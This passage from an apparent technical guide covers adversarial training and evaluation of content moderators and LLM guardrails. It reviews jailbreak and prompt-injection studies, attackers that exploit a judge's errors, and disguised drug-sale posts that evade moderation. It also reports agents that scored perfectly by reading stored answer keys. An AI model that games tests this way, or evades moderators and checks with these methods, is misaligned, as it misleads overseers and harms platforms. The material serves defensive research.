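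Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) study a setting closer to neural networks in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*. Each player adjusts the inputs of a smooth function, much as training adjusts a network's weights, and the function's output serves as p or q. The players still circle, but they can also get stuck. If small changes to a player's inputs have no effect on the output, that player stops learning even while the other side exploits it. Training then looks finished because nothing is changing, but the resting point is not an equilibrium of the game.

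Over a full circle in the marketplace game, though, p averages 0.4 and q averages 0.5, their equilibrium values. Flokas and colleagues show that averaging over time also recovers the equilibrium in at least some of their games. A marketplace could therefore come close to the 60 percent guarantee by saving versions of its moderator throughout training and drawing one at random for each post. The version it has when training stops will usually fall short.

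### Safe answers at an equilibrium

Liu, Jiang and colleagues analyse a game in which an attacker sends a prompt and a chat model answers it. A judge scores an unsafe answer −1 and a safe one 0 or more, and a plain refusal always counts as safe. The chat model's objective is to maximise this score, and the attacker's is to minimise it.

Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at an equilibrium some prompt draws an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the chat model's average to −1. Since the attacker is already doing as well as it can, the chat model's average must already be −1. But the chat model could average at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

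*MAGIC* points out that this theorem only controls averages when answers vary. If a chat model scores +1 for a safe answer and −1 for an unsafe one, and answers a prompt safely nine times in ten, it averages +0.8 and satisfies the theorem. *MAGIC* also offers a stronger theorem in which every answer is safe, but the proof requires the chat model to give its best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. That assumes most of the conclusion, and *MAGIC* acknowledges that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models.

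For moderation, the more serious problem is the refusal. The proof needs an option that is safe against every attack and never penalized. On the marketplace, blocking an allowed post earns −1, so blocking everything does not qualify. Removing this penalty would make the proof work, but the theorem would then permit a moderator that blocks every post. *MAGIC*'s theorem has this gap. Its reward gives 1 point for a harmless answer and subtracts 0.5 for refusing a harmless request, so a wrong refusal still scores 0.5 and counts as safe.

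Liu, Jiang and colleagues respond by barring the chat model from refusing harmless requests, and they state that the theorem then applies unchanged. However, the proof compares the chat model with one that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. The replacement would have to be a perfect moderator, one that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one. The theorem would hold if such a moderator were among the available options. In the marketplace game, neither tuning is perfect, and the equilibrium lets 40 percent of offers through.

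The proof also lets the attacker send any prompt. In training, a penalty keeps the attacker near its starting model, so an equilibrium could guarantee safety at most against the prompts such an attacker can write. Real sellers don't have this constraint. The judge also always determines what counts as safe.

### Why free choice matters

Paulus and colleagues prove that their game between separate chat models has exactly one equilibrium, although the game isn't zero-sum. Their proof assumes *tabular* strategies, meaning that a model's response probabilities for one prompt can change without affecting those for any other. The best answer to a prompt therefore doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it.

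In the marketplace game, such a moderator could be tuned for A and B at once, so the sellers would have no reason to alternate. The circling comes entirely from the trade-off between the two disguises, which the tabular assumption removes. A neural network uses the same weights for all posts, so learning to catch B can make it worse at catching A. The size of this effect has to be measured. A large model may learn to catch both with almost no loss, in which case the theorem is a fair approximation. A small classifier may be closer to the table above.

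### DuoGuard's convergence theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues do not claim that training reaches an equilibrium, but Deng and colleagues do. In their game, the attacker earns the classifier's loss minus β times the attacker's KL divergence, a standard measure of distance, from the reference model. They prove that an equilibrium exists and that, for a suitable β, the updates converge to it linearly, meaning that the remaining distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed factor every two rounds.

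The proof assumes that each side replies perfectly to the other's current version. The attacker's perfect reply is the formula given earlier, p_ref(x) × exp(r/β), divided by its sum over all texts. The classifier's perfect reply gives each text the share of its appearances that came from harmful seeds. Two perfect replies in a row bring any two starting points closer together, provided that

4 / (α β δ γ^(1 + 1/β)) < 1

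In this condition, α is the attacker's smallest probability of writing any possible text, γ is the smallest probability that the classifier gives to either label, and δ is a lower bound on the sum in the attacker's formula. Deng and colleagues note that a large enough β satisfies the condition.

The definitions of α, γ and δ show how large β must be. If the attacker can write N different texts, α is at most 1/N, because the probabilities add up to 1. With two labels, γ is at most 1/2, and δ × γ^(1/β) cannot exceed 1. So β has to be greater than 8N. With only 1,000 possible texts, β would have to be above 8,000, while DuoGuard uses 0.01. A penalty that strong would stop the attacker from making any text more than about 0.01 percent more likely, relative to another, than the reference model does. The theorem therefore covers an attacker that has hardly learned anything. The condition is sufficient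 but not necessary, so training may well converge with a smaller β, though the proof doesn't show that it does.

In practice, DuoGuard's attacker and classifier also don't reply perfectly to each other. The attacker learns from a limited set of pairs, and the classifier trains on its accumulated errors instead of the attacker's current output.

Even a proof without these gaps would not show whether the equilibrium is good. The classifier's best response treats the seed's label as correct for whatever the attacker turns the seed into, so if the attacker turns offers of tablets into lamp advertisements, the classifier could still learn to remove lamp advertisements.

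### What the penalty costs

The penalty for leaving the reference model helps gradual learning settle, and in the marketplace game it makes the circles shrink. But it also moves the equilibrium. Suppose the attacker's reference model uses disguise A 90 percent of the time. The attacker will then use B as often as the equilibrium requires only if the moderator guards against B less. The moderator's balance point becomes p = 0.4 + β ln 9, where 9 is the reference model's odds of using A.

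| Penalty β | Share of posts checked with tuning for A | Caught in training | Caught if real sellers all use B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 60% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 63% | 30% |

Of the three settings, β = 0.3 gives the best training figure but the worst protection against real sellers. A team that raises the penalty to stabilize training should therefore test the moderator on disguises that the reference model rarely produces.

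### Using the theory to check a training run

Training has not reached an equilibrium if either side could do better by switching to another available strategy. This test follows from the definition of an equilibrium, so it doesn't depend on the theorems' premises. The untrained attacker is always available, so one check is whether it does better than the trained attacker against the trained defender. *DACE* reports the figures for this comparison with chat models, using 600 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

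| Defending chat model | Attack success, untrained attacker | Attack success, its own attacker after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC* | 10.50% | 3.83% |
| *DACE* | 10.33% | 5.33% |

Both attackers would have done better by undoing their training. This result is not conclusive, because the attackers also earned reward for things the test doesn't measure, such as provoking refusals of harmless prompts. Still, a defender can evidently have weaknesses left even when the attack success rate in training is low.

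The two attackers also performed differently against four chat models that neither had trained against. *MAGIC*'s attacker succeeded 43.88 percent of the time after 150 training steps. By step 300 it had lost its general ability to attack and succeeded 14.33 percent of the time, below the untrained attacker's 33.46 percent. *DACE*'s attacker, which earns extra reward for rarely used strategies, reached 67.71 percent.

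The result on averages gives another reason to train the moderator on past attacks as well as current ones. *DACE* keeps a store of attacks that worked, with a count of successes s and failures f for each. It estimates the chance that an attack still works as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f) and shrinks both counts by 10 percent every round, so old evidence fades. A new attack starts at 2/3. A single refusal, which could be luck, is not enough to remove it, but if the defender blocks it in each of the next two rounds, the estimate drops to 0.38 and the program discards it.

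In tests on saved versions, no *DACE* defender let through more than 1.88 percent of attacks from earlier rounds. *DACE* differs from *MAGIC* in both the attacker's reward and the defender's training, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of those changes. Discarding beaten attacks also carries some risk on a marketplace, because once the moderator reliably catches disguise A, A leaves the attack store and the moderator can begin to forget it. Keeping a small fixed share of old attacks in every batch would guard against that.

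## Using a model to judge who won

The equilibrium proofs assume the judge is always right. In training, the judge is a program or model that makes mistakes, and both sides earn reward for whatever it accepts.

A learned attacker can turn an offer of tablets into an advertisement for a lamp, so the seed post's label may no longer apply and a judge model has to check the new post. If the moderator outputs only a label, the judge decides whether the post still offers medicine, and a program can then work out who won. If the system under attack is a chat model, the judge also has to assess its answer, which may be a refusal, dangerous instructions or something in between.

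| Judge | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | Applies a fixed rule, such as searching for a string | Covers cases the designer never thought about |
| Safety classifier | Labels a text harmful or harmless | Makes most of its errors on particular kinds of text |
| Language model with a rubric | Scores a text against written criteria | Can credit the wrong kind of failure |
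| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two texts | Names a winner even when both are bad |
| Human review | A person reads the text | Slow and expensive, and people can be misled |

### Programmed checks

Wallace and colleagues used programmed checks for many of GPT-Red's tasks. In one, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking code counted as a violation. They report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this. The developer wouldn't mind a reply in Chinese, but the defender loses the round for giving one, so training may teach it to stop using Chinese. If the marketplace's check counted every post that names a medicine as an offer, the attacker could win by writing innocent questions about old tablets, and the moderator would learn to remove them.

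The software around a judge can also reward the wrong thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rewrote the instructions for another that graded code quality. One rewrite replaced the grading criteria with a placeholder. The grader then produced no ratings, and the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The default happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original grader's scores, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the broken instructions.

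In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) train an attacker against a financial-services guardrail at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. When the judge model's verdict is unreadable, their software scores the attack as failed and leaves that episode out of training.

### Classifiers and rubrics

A safety classifier is fast and needs no written criteria. Self-RedTeam uses one, as do Zhang and colleagues, whose classifier gives the attacker 1 point for an unsafe answer, half a point for a "controversial" one and nothing for a safe one. The half point gives a weak attacker something to learn from. But an attacker that always draws out controversial answers gets the same average score as one that draws out unsafe answers half the time and safe ones the rest.

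A language model with a rubric can apply a particular policy, but it may credit an attack for the wrong failure. Liu, Kemik and colleagues used the language model Opus 4.8 as their judge and found 274 attacks that it had wrongly credited with breaking the targeted policy. In their invented example, the attacker's goal is a chocolate-cake recipe, the reply gives out a woman's email address and phone number instead, and the judge reports a success. The leak is a real problem, but rewarding it doesn't teach the attacker to achieve its assigned goal. The team looked for cases where the judge's explanation suggested a mismatch, so the count can't be used to estimate how common the error is.

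GPT-Red's rubric for content-policy attacks measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. If only the answer counted, an attacker could score highly by supplying dangerous text and asking the defender to translate it. To prevent such exploits, Wallace and colleagues also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden material or don't resemble a plausible conversation.

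### Scoring one answer or comparing two

In AdvGame, the judge sees two answers together and decides which is better. Paulus and colleagues compared this with a *pointwise* judge, which scores each answer separately, with the higher score winning. Separate scores are useful only if the judge gives similar answers similar scores. The table gives attack success rates for the trained Qwen2.5 7B defender, with GPT-4o as the judge in testing.

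| Judge during training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

During training, the pointwise run had looked better, with higher validation rewards for both attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues call this misleading, because a different judge produced each run's rewards. They saw the same pattern with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which gave higher rewards than a 32-billion-parameter one. They suggest the models may have been exploiting the smaller judge's weaknesses. A reward curve alone doesn't show whether higher rewards come from better behaviour or a more lenient judge.

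The advantage of pairwise comparison may depend on the training algorithm. When the team trained with GRPO instead, the pairwise judge improved safety but noticeably reduced general usefulness, and they kept the pointwise version for their main results.

Comparison also needs a separate check that the texts are valid. If the attacker turns the tablet offer into two different lamp advertisements, one of them still wins, and training makes the attacker more likely to produce it. AdvGame therefore skips a seed if neither rewrite keeps the seed's meaning.

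### How an attacker concentrates a judge's errors

Suppose the marketplace's judge labels 5 percent of harmless rewrites as harmful. The attacker writes 1,000 posts, of which 500 still offer tablets and 500 no longer do. The moderator approves 10 of the posts that offer tablets and all 500 harmless ones. The judge credits the attacker with 10 real wins and 25 false ones, so 71 percent of the credited wins are judge errors before the attacker has learned anything. This share rises as the moderator improves, because real wins become rarer while the number of false wins stays the same.

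The attacker can exploit the judge's errors much more if they are concentrated in one kind of post. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 80 percent of harmless posts that mention a pharmacy ("lamp, £15, collect outside the pharmacy") and almost none of the others. If 6 percent of the harmless rewrites mention a pharmacy, the overall error rate is still about 5 percent. But harmless posts that mention a pharmacy win 80 percent of the time and real offers win only 2 percent, so reinforcement learning will favour the pharmacy posts. The table keeps the moderator fixed while the attacker changes.

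| Harmless rewrites that mention a pharmacy | Judge's error rate on harmless rewrites | False wins | Real wins | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 25 | 10 | 3.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 200 | 10 | 21% |
| 100% | 80% | 400 | 10 | 41% |

The judge has not changed, and the true attack success rate is 1 percent throughout. Each false win also penalizes the moderator for a correct approval, so the moderator will learn to remove posts that mention a pharmacy.

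An attacker can benefit from such errors even without learning. If each harmless rewrite of a seed independently has a 5 percent chance of fooling the judge, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of 64 rewrites will.

### A judge that passed more wrong answers

The clearest experiment on this effect used school mathematics problems, not moderation. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer the problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer answers the judge had accepted over ones it had rejected. Zhou also prevented the model from reasoning at length before answering, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge might accept. A separate program checked each final answer against the answer key, but its results were not used in training.

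On 1,319 test problems, training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm (DPO) and data but rewarded responses that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy barely changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO.

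Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou used a panel of three judges, each from a different model family, and accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel still accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers before training and 55 percent after. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, that share rose to 73 percent.

Making the judge write down its own answer before assessing the model's did work. In a smaller test, the judge accepted 72 percent of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2 percent when it had to commit to an answer first. The method requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, it made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

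In moderation, the post corresponds to the problem, and the moderator's label and explanation to the answer. A judge could therefore label the post before seeing anything the moderator wrote. This should help against moderators like Meta's, which learned to write fluent explanations with no basis in the policy. It protects less against the attacker, because the judge still has to read the attacker's post.

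Zhou also shows that the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When the model was allowed to reason first, its accuracy was about 84 percent and the gap was 0.086. An accurate moderator therefore limits this kind of error on ordinary posts, but a learned attacker keeps looking for posts that the moderator gets wrong.

### Safety judges on real attacks

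Human checks of chat-model outputs suggest that safety judges have the same weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people rated only 1,437 (22 percent) of 6,642 outputs harmful, although one automatic judge had flagged all of them as successful attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

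These results understate how well the judges do on ordinary outputs. The sample excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, because the first judge did not flag them. But the sample is a fair model of the difficult part of training, since an attacker that earns reward from a judge also produces outputs that the judge flags.

The errors also changed which attack appeared strongest. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts and keeps the output that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision.

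One difficulty is that many answers are only partly harmful. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes an audit in which two people rated 240 answers, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. After settling their differences, they still labeled 108 answers ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times.

### Training one guardrail with another as judge

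An existing guardrail is a convenient judge, but training with it can give the moderator the same blind spots. Suppose the marketplace's judge doesn't recognise "buttons" as some sellers' word for tablets. When the attacker uses the word and gets past the moderator, the judge labels the post harmless and the attacker gets no reward, so it doesn't learn to keep using the word. If the moderator correctly blocks the post, it gets a penalty for over-blocking. Training can therefore teach the moderator to allow offers it used to block.

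This mistake would not show up in any training score, because the same judge produces them all. The judge would count each approval of a "buttons" offer as correct, so accuracy would appear to rise as the moderator copied the mistake. The error on pharmacy posts is easier to notice, because the attacker seeks out those posts and its success rate climbs. When the judge mistakes an offer for a harmless post, it does not count the offer as a win for the attacker.

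A test that reuses the training judge, as *MAGIC*'s did on WildGuardTest, has the same limitation.

Liu, Kemik and colleagues give an example of the difference between agreeing with a judge and being right. Opus is slow, taking a median of 3.6 seconds on a related checking task, so they trained Laya, a small classifier with 421 million parameters, on its verdicts. Laya takes 27 milliseconds, and training raised its agreement with Opus on unseen attacks from 52.7 to 92.3 percent. But some of Opus's verdicts were wrong, and the agreement score counts matching them as success. The team did not test Laya on Opus's 274 known errors. Jev, a model they did not train on Opus's labels, correctly rejected 223 of them.

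### Checking the judge during training

A second judge, from a different model family and not used for the reward, can give an early warning. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes using GPT-4o this way at test time, along with human review that largely agreed with the automatic scores. Agreement between models is weaker evidence. *Coin Flip* reports kinds of request on which its safety judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, and Zhou's judges from other families also accepted more wrong answers after training. Growing disagreement between judges is therefore a good reason to investigate, but human review is still needed when they agree. If the team starts using the second judge for reward, it needs a new one for checking.

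People should review the episodes with the highest reward, because exploited errors concentrate there. The workload can be manageable. Liu, Kemik and colleagues generate 48 attacks in each of 50 rounds, or 2,400 in a whole run, so one person could read every credited win. For a larger run, the marketplace could check 100 randomly chosen wins at each stage. If none of them is false, the share of false wins at that stage is probably below 3 percent.

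Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before they decide. They also need an "unsure" option, and training can leave out the kinds of post they often mark this way. Human approval is not a safe reward either. Wen and colleagues, cited by Zhou, found in 2025 that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who rate them.

People also need to read posts that came from harmful seeds but that the judge called harmless, because reviewing the wins will not uncover the "buttons" problem. Some of these posts will be lamp advertisements, and the rest will be offers that the judge missed. This takes much less work than searching a live platform for missed violations, because every post in the sample started as a violation.

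The team has to repeat these checks as the attacker changes. At the start of the pharmacy example, 10 of the 35 credited wins are real, a precision of 29 percent. If the marketplace applied that precision to the final reported success rate of 41 percent, it would estimate true attack success at 12 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent. Each check has to sample the newest attacks, because the judge's error rate on a fixed set of test posts would stay at 5 percent throughout.

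Planted cases are another safeguard. Wahi's agents once scored 100 percent by reading stored answer keys, though their true success rate was 68 percent. Wahi now plants *canary cases*, which no agent can pass legitimately, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. The marketplace could store the wrong label for a few clear-cut posts and keep those posts out of training. A moderator that reproduced the wrong labels would have to be reading the stored labels.

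Wahi also lets programmed checks overrule a judge's approval, but never lets the judge overrule a programmed rejection. Liu, Kemik and colleagues do something similar for attacks meant to get personal data past a detector. The attacker gets no reward unless it includes a particular name or number. The marketplace could likewise give its simulated seller a product and a price, then ask a model that has not seen them what the post is selling and for how much. A program would compare the answers with the assigned product and price.

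The check has to recognise values even when an attack disguises them. In a test on 800 queries about attacks, matching text read from an image of the attack missed 19 percent of the values present, while Jev missed 3 percent. Each miss cancels the reward for a valid attack, so an overly strict check would discourage the disguises that the moderator most needs to practise on.

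## Testing a moderator against attackers it has not met

At the end of training, the marketplace has a moderator that beats its simulated sellers, according to its own judge. Real sellers have other habits, and the score includes the judge's mistakes. The final tests therefore need new attackers, a judge that played no part in the reward, and posts from ordinary members. It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first:

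1. Run the moderator on fixed benchmarks.
2. Run it against rule-based attackers that the team kept out of training.
3. Freeze it and train a new attacker against it.
4. Ask people to get past it.
5. Run it on ordinary traffic, without enforcing its decisions, to measure over-blocking.

A moderator that does badly on an early test can go back to training before the team pays for the later ones.

### Fixed benchmarks

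A fixed benchmark is a stored set of labelled examples. It is quick to run and shows whether an update has broken something that used to work, but it is a poor guide to how a moderator will handle new ways of disguising banned content.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrails on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones, many of which put a harmful request in a business or research setting. Qwen3Guard 8B did best on the published prompts, getting 91.0 percent right, but got only 33.8 percent right on the new ones. It may have seen the published prompts in training, though Young notes that a difference in style between the two sets could also explain the gap.

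The mix of prompts also affects these scores. About 500 of the published prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. LlamaGuard 3 8B fell from 51.1 to 24.8 percent, but it allows nearly every harmless prompt, which raises its score on the published set. Young's separate figures for harmful and harmless prompts imply that it caught about 22 percent of the harmful published prompts and 19 percent of the harmful new ones, so it was almost as weak on the published prompts as on the new ones. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 91 and 30 percent, so it did catch far fewer of the new harmful prompts. Teams should therefore report results on harmful and harmless examples separately.

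Old attacks can also be too weak to test a guardrail. Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, study guardrails for AI agents that use tools. The fixed attacks in the public benchmark AgentDojo succeeded against an agent with no guardrail only 0.1 percent of the time, so even a useless guardrail would look excellent. They then rebuilt a set of scenarios, most from AgentDojo, with an attacker that reads every reply and adapts. It succeeded against the same unprotected agent 66.3 percent of the time. The new attacker also had five attempts at each scenario and could alter the user's messages, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole difference.

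### Scripts kept out of training

A held-out rule-based attacker can reveal simulator exploitation only if it differs enough from the training scripts. If the marketplace trained its moderator on ten ways of swapping letters, testing it on an eleventh reveals very little. Holding out every split offer is a much better test of whether the moderator relies on meaning. The team can also hold back the most recent real evasions, since the moderator will always face evasions newer than its training data.

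*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail for chat models against whole families of attack that were held out of training. The attacker is a language model that applies and combines written strategies, and its collection grew from 50 strategies to 200 while the guardrail trained against it. Attacks from the held-out families got past an early version of the guardrail 54 percent of the time and the final version 26 percent of the time. When the collection stayed at 50 strategies, the final figure was 49 percent, so more variety in training helped the guardrail against unfamiliar attacks.

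### EvoHarmBench

EvoHarmBench is the published test closest to the marketplace's problem. Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts cover advertising that draws users to other sites, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its author had disguised it. The team then grouped similar posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25, and each cluster goes through twelve rounds of rewriting.

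1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster using one shared strategy.
2. The moderator under test decides whether to block each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A comparison model scores each rewrite from 0 to 1 for how recognisable the original harm still is.
4. Another model call reads these results and proposes a better strategy, which the program keeps only if the cluster's score rises.

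A rewrite counts as a successful attack only if it gets past the moderator and has a recognisability score of at least 0.5. If the moderator approves one rewrite that scores 0.9 and another that scores 0.2, and blocks a third that scores 1.0, only the first is a success. The threshold prevents the attacker from succeeding by changing the subject, for example from tablets to lamps.

Jian and colleagues tested seven leading language models as moderators. The models missed an average of 38.4 percent of the posts before any rewriting. After twelve rounds of rewriting, the average attack success rate was 80.3 percent, ranging from 73.0 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8 percent for GLM 5.1. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with a success rate of 62.5 percent, and pornography was the easiest, at 91.7 percent. Success rose fastest in the first few rounds and then levelled off.

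They also fine-tuned three smaller models on 5,000 posts from a real platform, half of them harmful, and ran the same test before and after.

| Moderator | Attack success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

One model improved by three points, and the other two didn't improve. This is good evidence that a few thousand ordinary labels don't protect a small model from persistent rewriting. The study doesn't show whether adversarial training would help, because none of its moderators had trained against an attacker.

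The result also depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack success rate was 73.0 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the rewriter, 39.9 percent with Qwen3 32B and 12.3 percent with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 refused, removed the violation or returned a warning for 79 percent of the requests. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of chat models. The attacking model's refusals used up three of the ten attack turns against one target, which made that target look more robust. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the team also reports how often its attacker refused.

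The recognisability score is less reliable than the rule suggests. People reviewed 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator and judged 84 percent of those scoring at least 0.5 to be harmful, compared with 77 percent of those scoring lower, so the score barely distinguishes harmful rewrites from harmless ones. Jian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as lower bounds because the score misses many harmful rewrites, but it also counts some harmless ones. If the same percentages hold for the seven leading models, their true average attack success rate is between about 67 and 83 percent, depending on how many of the uncounted rewrites also got past the moderator. Even the bottom of that range is far above 38.4 percent.

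EvoHarmBench can't measure over-blocking, because it contains no harmless posts. A moderator that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero and rank first.

### A new attacker for the finished moderator

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, show how much a defence's reported strength can depend on who attacks it. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose an attack method that suited its design, tuned it and gave it plenty of computing power. The methods were gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search that mutates successful prompts, and manual attacks by human testers. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

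Some of the defences were models that developers had trained on attacks prepared in advance. Attacks on one of these models succeeded 2 percent of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96 percent of the time under the adaptive search. Others were separate filters, or guardrails. The search got past three of the four filters more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth 71 percent of the time, though it used the filter's confidence score, which a seller would not have. Many of the successful texts looked innocent out of context, and Nasr and colleagues conclude that the filters could not have caught them without flagging far more harmless text. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge don't explain the results.

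These failures count most against training on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that for image classifiers, only training that keeps searching for new attacks has given real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. One detector among the 12 defences had trained in a min-max game against an attacker, and it failed too. Qi and colleagues tested *MAGIC* defenders, which are co-trained with an attacker. Their own attacker, with up to 60 queries per request, succeeded more than 92 percent of the time against every released defender they tested.

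*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) provides a useful example of the third test. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each finished chat model, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model. They then test the attacker on 85 harmful requests not used in its training. The attacker gets eight sessions of five attempts at each request, and a request counts as broken if any of the 40 attempts succeeds.

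Counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds is strict. An attacker that succeeded on 1 percent of independent attempts would break about 33 percent of requests within 40 attempts. A team should therefore report success after several numbers of attempts, such as one, four and 40, because a single figure can't be compared with one from a test that allowed a different number of attempts.

For the marketplace, the new attacker should start from a different language model than the training attacker did, so that the two are less likely to behave alike. The team should train it on one set of offers and test it on another. The test is worth running twice, with different limits on what the attacker can see. If it sees only what a seller sees, the result estimates the present risk. If it also sees the moderator's probabilities, the result shows how high the risk could be with a better-informed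 attacker.

If the marketplace tells sellers why it removed their posts, the test attacker needs to see the same notices. In Man and colleagues' experiments, an attacker succeeded 30.3 percent of the time when the guardrail gave no explanation for its rejections and 39.3 percent of the time when it explained them under hand-written rules.

### When only one kind of attack has stopped working

A moderator can also become more resistant to one method of attack without becoming harder to fool in general. The clearest example comes from image classifiers. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained some classifiers by supervised learning and others by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right label. They also trained versions of each with adversarial examples. The table shows the share of images each classifier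 still labelled correctly under four attacks. The attacks differ in how they may change an image, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Training | Standard gradient attack | Stronger gradient attack | Search without gradients | Images made to fool the supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.0% | 15.4% | 11.6% | 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
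| Supervised, with adversarial examples | 5.0% | 24.9% | 19.6% | 9.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial examples | 48.6% | 36.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% |

A gradient attack changes the image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. In the classifier trained by plain reinforcement learning, the gradient was weak and kept changing direction, so the standard attack made little progress. Attackers could still fool this classifier with images they had developed against a different one. A team that ran only the standard attack would have ranked plain reinforcement learning first, but combining it with adversarial examples worked better against the other three attacks.

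Text moderators can also seem more robust than they are. An attacker trained on the moderator's probabilities learns from differences between scores, such as 0.90 for one rewrite and 0.97 for another. Meta's reasoning moderators gave nearly every post a probability close to 0 or 1. Against a moderator like that, every blocked rewrite scores about 0.99, so the attacker cannot tell which came closest to passing. Its success rate falls, although the same disguises might still work for a seller who finds them by chance.

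A moderator can look robust because the attacker trained against it failed to learn. To check for this, the marketplace can run an attacker that learns only from whether a post stayed up, and can try attacks made for a different moderator. Reused attacks normally do worse than tailored ones. In EvoHarmBench, rewrites tuned against one leading model succeeded 72 to 77 percent of the time against that model and 49 to 55 percent of the time against others. If reused attacks do better than tailored ones on the marketplace's moderator, the tailored attacker has probably failed to learn, and its low success rate is not evidence of robustness.

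### Human testers

People still find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios where they could compare people with an automated search, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants collectively broke every scenario. The comparison favours the humans, since a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, but a marketplace faces the same problem when hundreds of sellers try to get past its moderator at once.

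Nasr and colleagues recommend telling testers how the defence works. For the marketplace, that would mean showing them the policy, the removal notices and a description of the moderator's training. Some testers should know the trade, because the best code words come from people who understand what buyers already know. A second group can play the buyers, and an attack should count only if this group can tell what is for sale and for how much. The testers can also write harmless posts they expect the moderator to remove, such as an advertisement for a tin of old buttons, to give the team look-alikes that no script would produce.

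### Ordinary traffic

A moderator can score well on attack tests by blocking too much, so the last test has to measure how often it blocks harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues trained a guardrail on disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and it allowed 98.8 percent of a set of everyday questions about physical objects. When they removed the harmless prompts from training, the guardrail caught more of the harmful prompts but allowed only 58.2 percent of the everyday questions, so it would have looked better if judged on recall alone.

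Benchmarks of harmless text vary widely in difficulty. The full guardrail allowed nearly 100 percent of the prompts in six standard sets but only 80.0 percent in a set of harmless requests on sensitive topics. Neither figure predicts how many real posts a platform would wrongly remove, because that depends on how often its members write harmless posts about sensitive topics.

The direct way to measure how many allowed posts a new moderator would remove is to run it in *shadow mode*, where it labels real posts but the platform ignores its decisions. Suppose it labels a million posts on a marketplace and flags 9,000. Reviewers check a random 500 of the flagged posts and find that 150, or 30 percent, break no rules. The moderator would therefore have wrongly removed about 2,700 posts, give or take 400. A random 500 posts from all traffic would have included only one or two of these mistakes,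 too few for a useful estimate.

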